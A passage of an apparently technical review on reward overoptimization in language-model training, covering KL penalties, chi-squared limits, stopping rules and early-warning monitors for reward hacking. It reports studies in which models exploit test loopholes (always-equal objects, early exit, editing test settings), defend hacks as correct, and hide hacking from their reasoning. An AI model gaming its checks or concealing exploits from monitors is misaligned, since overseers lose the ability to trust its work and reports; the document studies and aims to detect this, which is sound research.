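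Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that are missing from the data. The policy affects the training loss only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives the two answers in each pair. Suppose that raters are evenly split between answers A and B, and that the starting model finds both equally likely. A policy that gives each of them a probability of 50% then has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and puts the other 98% on an answer nobody has rated.

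### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one found the reward model's flaws sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy also moved away from its starting point more slowly, so its peak probably came after more training steps.

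Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that larger policies peaked earlier in some runs. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories with online DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and another language model, the judge, picks the better story in each pair. The judge had 4 billion parameters and reasoned before choosing. Policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

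These results don't directly contradict each other, because Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training steps. The kind of judge also affected when performance peaked. With a judge of the same size that gave its verdict without reasoning, the eight-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how useful it was in training. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model, yet the policies trained with direct judges reached a higher gold rating in seven of eight comparisons. They also lost less after the peak, 60 points on average compared with 130. (The ratings use the Elo system, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into a score.)

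Comparing only the final checkpoints would have made a specially trained reasoning judge look worse than an untrained one, even though its policy reached a higher peak. With the trained judge, a policy with four billion parameters peaked at 803 points but fell to 501 by step 460. With the untrained judge, the policy had 542 points at that step.

The advantage of the direct judges is less certain than the ratings suggest. The gold model also answered without reasoning and belonged to the same model family, so it may have shared the direct judges' preferences. A different model compared the best stories from each kind of training and chose those from the direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show a clear preference. In one setting with a direct judge, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. Because answers can get a high gold rating despite an obvious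 loss of variety, a team should read some of them before keeping the checkpoint with the best score.

### A geometric account and a stopping rule

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically for small environments with a limited number of states and actions. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each list gives the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a flat-sided shape called a polytope. A policy's expected reward is the dot product of its point with the list of rewards, so each reward function defines the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

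Training moves the policy's point in the proxy reward's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, both rewards rise at first. When the point reaches a side of the polytope, it has to move along that side. The proxy reward still rises, but more slowly, and the true reward falls if the new direction of movement is more than 90° from the true reward's direction.

Between changes of direction, each reward changes at a constant rate per unit of distance. The true reward can therefore peak at a sharp corner, unlike the fitted curves for language models, which have a flat top.

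Let θ be the largest angle that the team thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, and let φ be the angle between the proxy and the current direction of movement. In the worst case, the angle between the true reward and the direction of movement is θ + φ, so the true reward starts to fall once θ + φ exceeds 90°. The stopping rule therefore ends training at that point, or equivalently when cos φ is less than sin θ.

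The team can measure cos φ without knowing the true reward, because it is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance divided by the highest rate possible in any direction. The rule stops training as soon as this ratio drops below sin θ. If θ is 10°, training stops when the proxy reward's rate of increase falls below 17% of the maximum. The threshold is 50% if θ is 30° and 87% if θ is 60°.

The true reward is guaranteed not to fall only if θ is a real upper bound and the team can calculate the occupancy measures. If the rate of proxy gain also declines steadily during training, the rule picks the checkpoint with the best worst-case true reward. Otherwise, it may stop at a worse checkpoint, but it still prevents the true reward from falling.

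The rule is cautious because it stops training when any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most would keep rising. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues on grids, trees and random worlds, the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every drop but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

A language model has too many possible states to list, so a team would have to estimate the distances from rollouts, which could take a lot of compute and give noisy results. Choosing θ is probably harder. A team could estimate the angle by comparing proxy scores with expert ratings, but if the policy hasn't yet found an exploit, the rated answers won't include it. The estimated angle would then be too small, and the policy could learn the exploit without triggering the rule.

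## What a limit on KL divergence can and cannot prevent

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires a team to guess how far the proxy might be from the true reward. A limit on KL divergence is easier to apply, because the team can estimate the divergence from the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to each rollout. If true performance is declining slowly, such a limit can end the run before it has fallen very far. The limit offers much less protection against a single exploit, which can go from very rare to common without increasing the divergence much.

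### Penalties, caps and stopping rules

A *KL penalty* reduces the reward by β times the divergence, so the policy is pushed to diverge further only when the gain in reward exceeds the added penalty. A *cap* allows any policy whose divergence is at most K, and training optimizes the reward within that limit. A *stopping rule* leaves the reward unchanged and ends the run when the divergence reaches K.

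If training finds the best possible policy, both the penalty and the cap multiply each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is its proxy reward, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. With a cap, β is whatever value makes the divergence equal K. Some training programs approximate a cap by adjusting β during the run, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso describe in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). A stopping rule has no such formula, because the policy at divergence K depends on the path training took.

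Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty does more than stopping early. They trained a policy against a reward model, both with 1.2 billion parameters, using penalties of different strengths. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same at every penalty strength. A penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so they left the penalty out of their other experiments. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

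PPO has a built-in penalty on moving away from a recent policy, which makes divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly. In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on moving away from the starting policy, but the paper doesn't explain why.

Later experiments suggest that other things matter besides the distance from the starting policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two schemes that would give the same policy if each round of training reached its optimum. One weakens the penalty each round, from β to β/2 to β/3. The other keeps β fixed but resets the reference, so that each round penalizes divergence from the previous round's policy. The weakening penalty did notably better than a fixed one, and the resets did better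 still.

### How the budget should grow with the data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias work out how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of these responses are possible answers. The policy can learn about the rewards only from M comparisons between pairs of responses. With a budget of K nats, its average gain over a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most

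σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof gives two limits on the gain, and the smaller one applies. One comes from the KL budget K. For any t > 0, a standard inequality for KL divergence limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are possible answers to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the prompt's other possible answers, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which is on average no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

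With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the data can support a KL budget of 7.6 nats and a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations. With ten times as many comparisons, these rise to 9.9 nats and 4.5 standard deviations. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, or by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and selected among them with best-of-n sampling or by reweighting them as an ideal KL penalty would. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score with noise-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones.

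This is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well without the square root (99.0% against 99.2%). The advice about budgets also depends on where the peak occurs, and the fits describe only its height.

The model leaves out the harm that a KL budget is supposed to prevent, which comes from optimizing a flawed proxy too far. In the proof that a policy can come close to the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. Such a proxy has no systematic flaw, so a budget that is too large brings no further gain but does no harm. The model also treats responses as independent, so it can't represent a reward model that learns one wrong rule, such as "longer is better", and applies it to thousands of answers.

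The budgets also don't carry over to reinforcement learning, since Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. In the previous section's worked example, true performance under reinforcement learning peaked at 20 nats, about twice the KL divergence of choosing the best of 60,000 answers.

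### The KL cost of an exploit

Suppose an exploit starts in a share p of responses and training raises it to a share q. The smallest divergence that allows this is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The policy reaches this minimum if it changes only how often it exploits, without changing the relative probabilities among exploiting responses or among other responses. Any other change adds to the divergence.

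In its experiments, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", which appeared in about 0.16% of stories at the start of training. For q = 50%, the first term is 0.5 × log(312.5) = 2.87 and the second is −0.35, so reaching that rate requires a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats per response. For q = 100%, the second term is zero and the required divergence is log(625), or 6.4 nats.

| Starting rate | Cost of reaching 10% | Cost of reaching 50% | Cost of reaching 100% |
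|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.32 nats | 2.5 nats | 6.4 nats |
| 0.01% | 0.60 nats | 3.9 nats | 9.2 nats |
| One in a million | 1.06 nats | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |

A budget of 20 nats allows any of these. If the exploit that appears in 0.16% of samples always got the highest score, even best-of-1,000 sampling, with a divergence of about 6 nats, would return it 80% of the time. Charting the divergence per token makes the change look even smaller, because 2.5 nats over a 1,000-token response averages 0.0025 per token.

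These figures are the minimum divergence needed, and in a real run much of the KL budget goes to changes in style, length and skill. But the exploit brings a lot of reward for the divergence it uses, so training that penalises divergence favours keeping it. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that very small but well-targeted changes could alter behaviour substantially with little divergence.

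A cap tight enough to contain the exploit would also prevent most of the useful learning. To guarantee that an exploit that starts at 0.16% of responses stays below 10%, a team would need a cap of 0.32 nats. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, that cap would limit the gain in true quality to 0.8 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gain that 100,000 comparisons could support.

A penalty has the same weakness. If the exploit earns one point more than every other response, the ideal policy multiplies its odds by exp(1/β):

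| β | Final rate of an exploit that starts at 0.16% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 97% |
| 0.04 | Almost 100% |

Lowering β by a factor of five is enough to take the exploit from nearly harmless to nearly total, and a team that doesn't know about the exploit can't tell whether its β is high enough. GRPO makes the penalty weaker than the table suggests, because dividing by the group's standard deviation turns a one-point difference between pass and fail into a difference of at least two.

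Resetting the reference also weakens the protection, because each reset lets the odds of the exploit grow by the same factor again. With β = 0.5, the exploit's probability would rise from 0.16% to 1.2% in the first round, then to 8%, 39% and 83% in the next three.

Moya and colleagues prove a guarantee for KL penalties, but it is too weak to help at common settings. If smooth training starts from the reference policy, the divergence can't exceed (1 − a₀)/β, where a₀ is the share of answers the verifier accepts at the start and β is the penalty coefficient. The hack rate can then change by at most the square root of half the divergence. For β = 0.04 and a₀ = 50%, the divergence is at most 12.5 nats. The resulting limit on the change in hack rate is 250 percentage points, which excludes no outcome because a rate can't change by more than 100.

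### When a hack earns the same as a correct answer

A KL penalty looks better when hacks and correct answers both earn one point, as they do when a program only checks whether the tests pass. The ideal policy then multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, so on each prompt hacks keep the same share of accepted answers, however strong the penalty (β) is. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this known result as a baseline in *Wrong the Same Way*. For example, if a policy starts out solving a prompt 20% of the time and hacking it 0.16% of the time, hacks make up about 0.8% of its accepted answers both before and after training. If the policy sometimes hacks the prompt but never solves it, every accepted answer is a hack from the start, and the penalty doesn't change that.

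Real training can do better or worse than this baseline. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication questions, using a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer per question. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, training without a KL penalty cut the share of hacks among accepted answers from about 13% to 2.5%. The verifier rejected that answer on the other questions, and because all questions share the same weights, this also made the answer less likely on the question where it was accepted. A penalty with β = 0.3 kept the share of hacks at its starting level, and accuracy ended at 82%, compared with 98% without the penalty.

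When the same wrong answer passed on every question, none of the questions trained the model away from it. At one higher learning rate, the share of hacks rose by 60 percentage points, and a KL penalty that held the policy near its starting point would have helped. Such a penalty helps only if the starting mix of hacks and correct answers is better than the mix training would reach, which a team usually can't know in advance. The model was very small and the researchers planted the wrong answers, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about larger models.

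### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

The damage can be worse when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, that is, when the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential decay. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then have arbitrarily high proxy reward while barely diverging from the starting policy and performing no better than it on the real task.

A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference model and still exploit the proxy reward, if it behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally produces an output whose proxy reward is far too high. Suppose that one in a billion of the reference model's responses has a proxy reward above 1,000, and that training raises the share of such responses to 1%. The average reward rises by roughly ten points or more, but the divergence is only 0.15 nats. If the chance of a reward above t falls as 1/t³,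 a policy could get the same gain from rewards above a million with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

The opposite holds when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. In that case, true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided it has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their reward distributions mostly had light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model gave unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points and require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. Their search covered a tiny part of all possible sequences, so it can't rule out rarer and more extreme errors.

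Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't explain the fall in true performance that Gao and colleagues measured, just as the normally distributed errors in the previous section couldn't. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, so that whatever earns an unusually high proxy score also tends to make the answer worse. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on human preferences has worked.

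The theorem also proves only that such policies exist, and it is unclear whether training would find them. With a simple penalty, Kwa and colleagues expect that reward and divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about caps, under which a policy can make its hacks more extreme without increasing its divergence. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as pass or fail, avoids the heavy-tail problem, but it doesn't prevent the ordinary exploit in the tables above, which needs a reward of only one point.

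### Chi-squared divergence

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes limiting the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) instead of the KL divergence. χ² is the average ratio of new to old probabilities, minus one, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. χ² therefore grows much faster when something rare becomes common. If the probability of an exploit changes from p to q, χ² is at least (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)).

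| Change | KL | χ² | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A greeting goes from 20% to 60% of responses | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| An exploit goes from 0.16% to 50% | 2.5 | 155.5 | 12.5 |
| Extreme outputs go from one in a billion to 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 316 |

The largest difference is in the last row, where the change has a smaller KL divergence than the greeting. The advantage is smaller for the ordinary exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of χ², which makes the penalty for the exploit 12.5 times the penalty for the greeting, compared with 6.6 times under KL.

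The square root comes from their theorem, which guarantees that the true reward won't fall below its starting level if the proxy gain, measured in standard deviations, is at least √((1 − r²)χ²). Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy. With r = 0.8, a policy that exploits half the time would have to gain about 7.5 standard deviations of proxy reward for the guarantee to apply.

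The guarantee depends on knowing the correlation r, and a rare exploit makes r hard to measure. If an exploit occurs in 0.16% of answers, a sample of 500 has a 45% chance of containing none. A team that misses the exploit could then overestimate r and set the penalty too low.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a learned reward model with a χ² penalty, a KL penalty, or no penalty. The median true reward was 16.94 with χ², 16.81 with KL, and 9.16 with no penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy. The large drop without a penalty is much clearer than the difference between the two penalties, which could easily be chance given five seeds each and a standard deviation of 0.27 for the KL runs. For each penalty, the results are from the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a team wouldn't normally be able to measure.

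In some longer tasks, the choice of what to compare mattered more than the choice of divergence. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a KL penalty on the choice of action in each state gave no improvement over the starting policy (−73.4 against −72.6). A KL penalty on how often the policy reached each combination of state and action gave −48.9, and replacing KL with χ² improved this only to −47.6. Small changes in each dose had added up to very different glucose levels. The same could happen with language models that act over many steps, though for single answers the two comparisons are equivalent.

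*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework, but none of the 2026 recipes below use χ² penalties.

### What current recipes use

Training with programmatic verifiers often uses a small KL term or none, as Li and colleagues note, but some 2026 papers still include one. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) both penalize divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses a coefficient of 0.1 with the stated aim of preventing overoptimization. By the calculation above, that coefficient would still let a one-point exploit grow from 0.16% to 97%. *expo* (2026) describes a fixed coefficient as standard in GRPO and proposes one that adapts during training.

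Other recipes use the KL term mainly to keep training stable. The baseline GRPO runs in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) use a coefficient of 0.04, but they penalize divergence from the policy that generated the current rollouts. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. For runs on school mathematics problems, the coefficient is 0.001. These are all research recipes, so they don't show how common KL terms are in the largest commercial runs.

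Recipes without a KL term usually still use *clipping*, a standard part of GRPO. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set fraction, clipping removes the incentive to push it further in that direction. This limits each update but not the total distance from the starting policy. With a limit of 20% per update, the probability of an exploit that depends on one token could grow from 0.16% to 50% in about 32 updates.

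*Gradient Regularization* tests another alternative, which penalizes policies whose reward would change sharply with small changes to the weights, because the proxy tends to be more accurate where the reward is flat. Moya and colleagues object that a flat reward can still be wrong. If a verifier accepts every answer, the reward is flat and the penalty has no effect, however many of the answers are wrong. They accept that the method has reduced hacking in particular tasks. But like a KL penalty, it uses no information about which accepted answers are correct, so it can't guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers.

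## Signs that come before visible exploitation

A KL limit can't distinguish an exploit from a harmless change, so a team also needs a way to notice an exploit while it is still rare. In 2022, Pan and colleagues reported sudden shifts between smaller and larger networks, with "little prior warning." Researchers have since looked for warnings within a single run. Deng and colleagues' simulator forecasts hacking before training begins, while the methods below examine checkpoints and rollouts during training.

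### What a model can explain before it hacks

The most detailed study is by Beigi and colleagues. In their coding run, described earlier, the gold score peaked well before hacking was common. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, using a test program with three planted loopholes. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before a test could fail, or write a settings file that changed how the tests ran. The prompts didn't mention the loopholes.

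The researchers tracked three abilities, which they group under the name PRIME (proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation). They measured each one in three ways:

- **Reasoning text.** Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the reasoning in the training rollouts and scored it from 0 to 5 for each ability.
- **Direct questions.** The researchers showed every checkpoint the same programs and asked about each one. The same two judges scored the answers.
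- **Activations.** These are the numbers inside the network as it processes a question. The researchers averaged them over examples with high scores, subtracted the average over examples with low scores, and measured how strongly each checkpoint's activations pointed in the resulting direction.

The table shows when each ability first passed the researchers' threshold of 0.25.

| Ability | Question to the model | Step, from answers | Step, from activations |
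|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness assessment | Does this program solve the task? | 27 | 22 |
| Proxy recognition | Would a limited set of tests accept it? | 47 | 43 |
| Exploit reasoning | How could it pass without solving the task? | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking began near step 164, so even exploit reasoning came about 60 steps earlier.

The early rise in correctness assessment may overstate how accurately the model judged correctness. The judges gave high scores for a clear, reasoned verdict and didn't check it against the gold tests, so a confident wrong answer could score well. At step 40, the model still defended 82% of the known hacks as correct in its reasoning. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the program failed the task.

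The activations gave the earliest signal, but the researchers calculated the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, when the model was already hacking. The key frequencies in the grokking network had the same drawback. A team monitoring a new run would have to take the directions from an earlier one, without knowing whether they still applied. The directions seem to contribute to hacking, since removing all three lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. Coding accuracy without a test program barely changed, from 61% to 59%, but with one, the model failed more often in ordinary ways.

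Reading the model's reasoning caught fewer exploit mechanisms than asking it directly. About a third of the mechanisms the model could explain when asked were missing from its reasoning during training. In the UK AI Security Institute's runs with Olmo, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the model's reasoning more often failed to reveal hacking with a KL penalty of 0.02 than with no penalty. Deng and colleagues warn that putting a hacking monitor into the reward may teach a model to hide its hacks.

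### Forecasts from quiet checkpoints

To forecast hacking, Beigi and colleagues combined the direct questions into one probe score, the share of known hacks for which the checkpoint's answers scored at least 4 on all three abilities. The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. A team couldn't have known in advance to use this threshold, which the researchers call descriptive, but they report the same order of events at nearby thresholds.

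They then sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by probe score and current hack rate. The table gives the average hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low probe score | Middle | High probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hardly hacked but had high probe scores were on average closer to heavy hacking than checkpoints that already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts but had low probe scores. So a low hack rate alone is poor evidence that the next 20 steps will be safe.

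However, the table doesn't separate the probe score from the step number. The score rises during training, so the checkpoints with high scores but no visible hacking probably came from later steps, closer to when hacking began. If all the runs began hacking at around the same step, the step number alone would have predicted the onset about as well. A stronger test would use runs that began hacking at very different steps, along with some that never hacked.

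The thresholds are also unlikely to carry over between models. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended training with a higher probe score than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.82 compared with 0.78), but hacked in fewer rollouts (48% compared with 65%). Ordinary instruction training had raised the score in all three model families compared, plausibly because a good code reviewer also needs to recognize a program that cheats its tests. A strong model might be able to explain all three loopholes before training, so its score would start high and would not be useful as a warning.

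The probe score also correlated with how often checkpoints gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, and accounted for 77% of the variation in that rate. Both rose during training, so part of the correlation may come from a shared trend, although the probe score rose about 45 steps earlier.

### The probe against a held-out test

The gold pass rate peaked near step 100, so the team could also have seen a warning before step 164 in an ordinary held-out test. With about 450 held-out problems, the size of the study's test set, a pass rate near 49% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so a drop of seven points between two evaluations would be fairly clear evidence that the decline wasn't due to chance. If the gold rate fell steadily from 49% at step 100 to 12% at step 200, it would have dropped that far by about step 120, almost exactly when the probe score passed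 0.35. A decline that began slowly would have taken longer to detect.

The held-out test also measures what the team cares about, and it works for loopholes that nobody has thought of. The probe needs examples of known hacks, which Beigi and colleagues chose using the gold tests, so a team that can build the probe in the same way can also run the held-out test.

The probe is still useful for explaining why a gold score falls, since there can be several causes. In this run, before open hacking took over, the model wrote more programs that passed the training tests honestly but failed some of the gold tests. A high probe score would be a reason to look for exploits instead of just adding tests. A team could also try asking the same questions on tasks that have no gold tests, but the study doesn't show whether this works.

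A much simpler test may be possible. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* measures how often a model follows a hint to give an odd number when that is rewarded. A late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released version of OpenAI's o3, but not when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward". A team could run this test on every checkpoint, though comparing only two can't show whether the habit appears before hacking does.

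### What happens when the reward changes

Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when the hack rate was 40% and the probe score was 0.74. They then continued training the copies with different rewards, without telling the model about the change.

Three copies had two of the loopholes closed and one left open. The model moved to the open one, and 60 steps later the hack rate was between 49% and 61%, depending on the loophole. Closing the loopholes a team knows about can therefore push the model towards one the team has missed. The model got better at explaining the open loophole 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more.

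In another copy, the researchers replaced the proxy with the gold reward. The hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the probe score stayed above 0.7. After 80 steps, they switched back to the flawed tests. Hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

Beigi and colleagues say the high probe score is consistent with this quick return, because gold reward stopped the hacking without removing the underlying ability. But the comparison with 164 steps exaggerates the difference. The model was still hacking in 3% of rollouts when the flawed tests came back, whereas the original run started from a much rarer exploit. In that run, hacking at quiet checkpoints with high probe scores rose from under 5% to 37% in 20 steps. The return was therefore no faster than the first rise from a similar hack rate, and ordinary growth from the remaining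 3% could explain it.

A low hack rate after a repair doesn't mean the model has returned to its original state. Random rewards did lower the probe score to about 0.15 within 70 steps, but they also give the model no reason to solve the tasks.

### Estimating exploits too rare to count

If an exploit occurs in one rollout in 20,000, measuring its rate directly takes many rollouts. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with *importance sampling*, which draws examples from a source where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference.

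Suppose a model starts its reasoning with a remark about fooling the tests in one rollout in 10,000, and then exploits half the time. Its exploit rate by this route is one in 20,000. Now take a second model that starts with the same remark 20% of the time. The estimate works like this:

1. Generate 1,000 openings from the second model. About 200 contain the remark.
2. Let the first model continue from each opening. About 100 of its answers exploit the tests.
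3. Count each exploit as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, the opening's probability under the first model divided by its probability under the second.
4. Divide the total, 0.05, by 1,000. The result is 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

The second model has to write openings that the first could plausibly write. EleutherAI made such a model by training a copy of the first model on exploits with the reasoning left out. When this copy was allowed to reason, it exploited the tests in about 34% of cases and usually stated its intention. Its openings were far more probable under the first model than openings written by Claude or by a model from another family.

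EleutherAI tested the method on checkpoints of GPT-OSS 20B as the model learned from worked examples of exploits. The true rates come from counting.

| Checkpoint | True exploit rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | About 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.3% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 6.6% | 5 times too low |

The estimates were worst when exploits were rarest, which is when a team would need them most. The method gives the right answer on average over endless samples, but a limited sample can miss the main route to an exploit. Suppose the model above also starts one rollout in 1,000 with innocent-looking reasoning that always ends in an accidental exploit, and the second model writes that opening once in 100,000 attempts. A sample of 1,000 openings from the second model has a 99% chance of missing it, which leaves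 the estimate about 20 times too low. If the opening did turn up once, it would add ten percentage points to the estimate and make it far too high.

EleutherAI found this kind of mismatch between early exploits, which mostly looked like accidents, and the openings from the second model, which described deliberate cheating. The share of exploiting answers whose reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" fell from 62.5% at checkpoint 15 to 16.7% at checkpoint 44. The model in Beigi and colleagues' coding run seems to have changed in a similar way, first defending its hacks as correct and later acknowledging them as failures.

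The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Measured over the first two or three checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated the 6 cases in which an exploit type later passed 10% from the 10 in which it didn't. EleutherAI points out that this was an easy test, because 8 of the 10 negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data. Nobody has shown that the trend can predict which exploits will grow within one reinforcement learning run.

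### Activations within a response

Some activation monitors work while the model is still writing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) tests one such monitor on three models with seven to eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on either ordinary instructions or examples of reward hacking. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A simple classifier then estimates whether each token came from the hacking version, and the monitor flags a response if the average estimate is at least 0.5.

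The researchers tested the monitor on new versions of the models, whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers, the monitor's F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags, and 1 is perfect. The signal was strongest early in the response for Llama and late for Qwen, so a monitor that reads only the first part of a response could work on one model and fail on another.

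"Early" here means early in a response, which is useful for stopping a bad answer before a user sees it, but the experiment doesn't show that the signal rises before hacking does during training. The average signal rose with the share of hacking examples, which is encouraging because a team could track that average across checkpoints. But the classifier learned to tell two fine-tuned versions apart, so it may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning data that a model trained by reinforcement learning wouldn't have.

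### Warnings from ordinary logs

Every training run already records rewards and KL divergence, so a warning based on these logs would take little extra work. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, tested such a warning on small models about the size of GPT-2. Two language models judged the answers, and a prompt counted as hacked if its proxy reward rose from one checkpoint to the next while the main judge's score fell. A statistical model used the earlier checkpoint's scores, KL divergence and other measurements to predict which prompts would be hacked. It caught 79% of them, but only one in six of its warnings was correct.

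Even this may overstate what the logs can predict. In the setting with the most hacking, the proxy reward and the judge's score both changed in 120 cases. They rose together in 26, fell together in 27, and moved in opposite directions in 67 (37 one way and 30 the other). Random noise would put about 30 cases in each of these four groups. Noise would also make the outcome partly predictable. If an answer starts with an unusually low proxy reward and an unusually high judge's score, both will tend to move back towards the average, so the proxy reward will tend to rise and the judge's score to fall.

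The study's advice to look at individual prompts is sounder. In 3 of 12 settings, some prompts met the definition of hacking, but the averages showed none. An exploit that works on 2% of prompts could likewise become dominant on those prompts without visibly changing an average. Other signals that are easy to compute come too late. For example, the variance of a hidden reward within a group peaks only once about half of the rollouts hack.

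### Rising autocorrelation

*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025), a research report on a personal blog, makes a bolder claim based on a theory from ecology and climate science. The theory is that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. Each measurement then looks more like the one before, so the correlation between successive measurements, called *autocorrelation*, rises towards 1.

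Chauhan tracked the hack rate separately for five levels of problem difficulty, subtracted the trend, and raised an alarm when the autocorrelation of the remainder exceeded 0.7. Chauhan reports 700 to 2,800 steps of warning with no false alarms.

These figures rest on few cases. Hacking began in 8 of the 20 combinations of four reward types and five difficulty levels, and the reported detection rates imply that the alarm caught 6 of them. Even if only 60% of such alarms were correct, six correct ones in a row would happen about 5% of the time. With the simplest reward, which scored only the final answer, the alarm caught one of three onsets. It apparently failed on the hardest problems, where hacking began first.

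It is also unclear why the theory should apply. Under the growth laws for a rare exploit, an exploit with a reward advantage becomes more common from the start, so there is no step at which honest behaviour becomes unstable. A tipping point could occur if the exploit first became rarer and later more common, for example because the model ran out of honest ways to improve. This may have happened in Wu and Tang's runs, where hacking fell and then returned.

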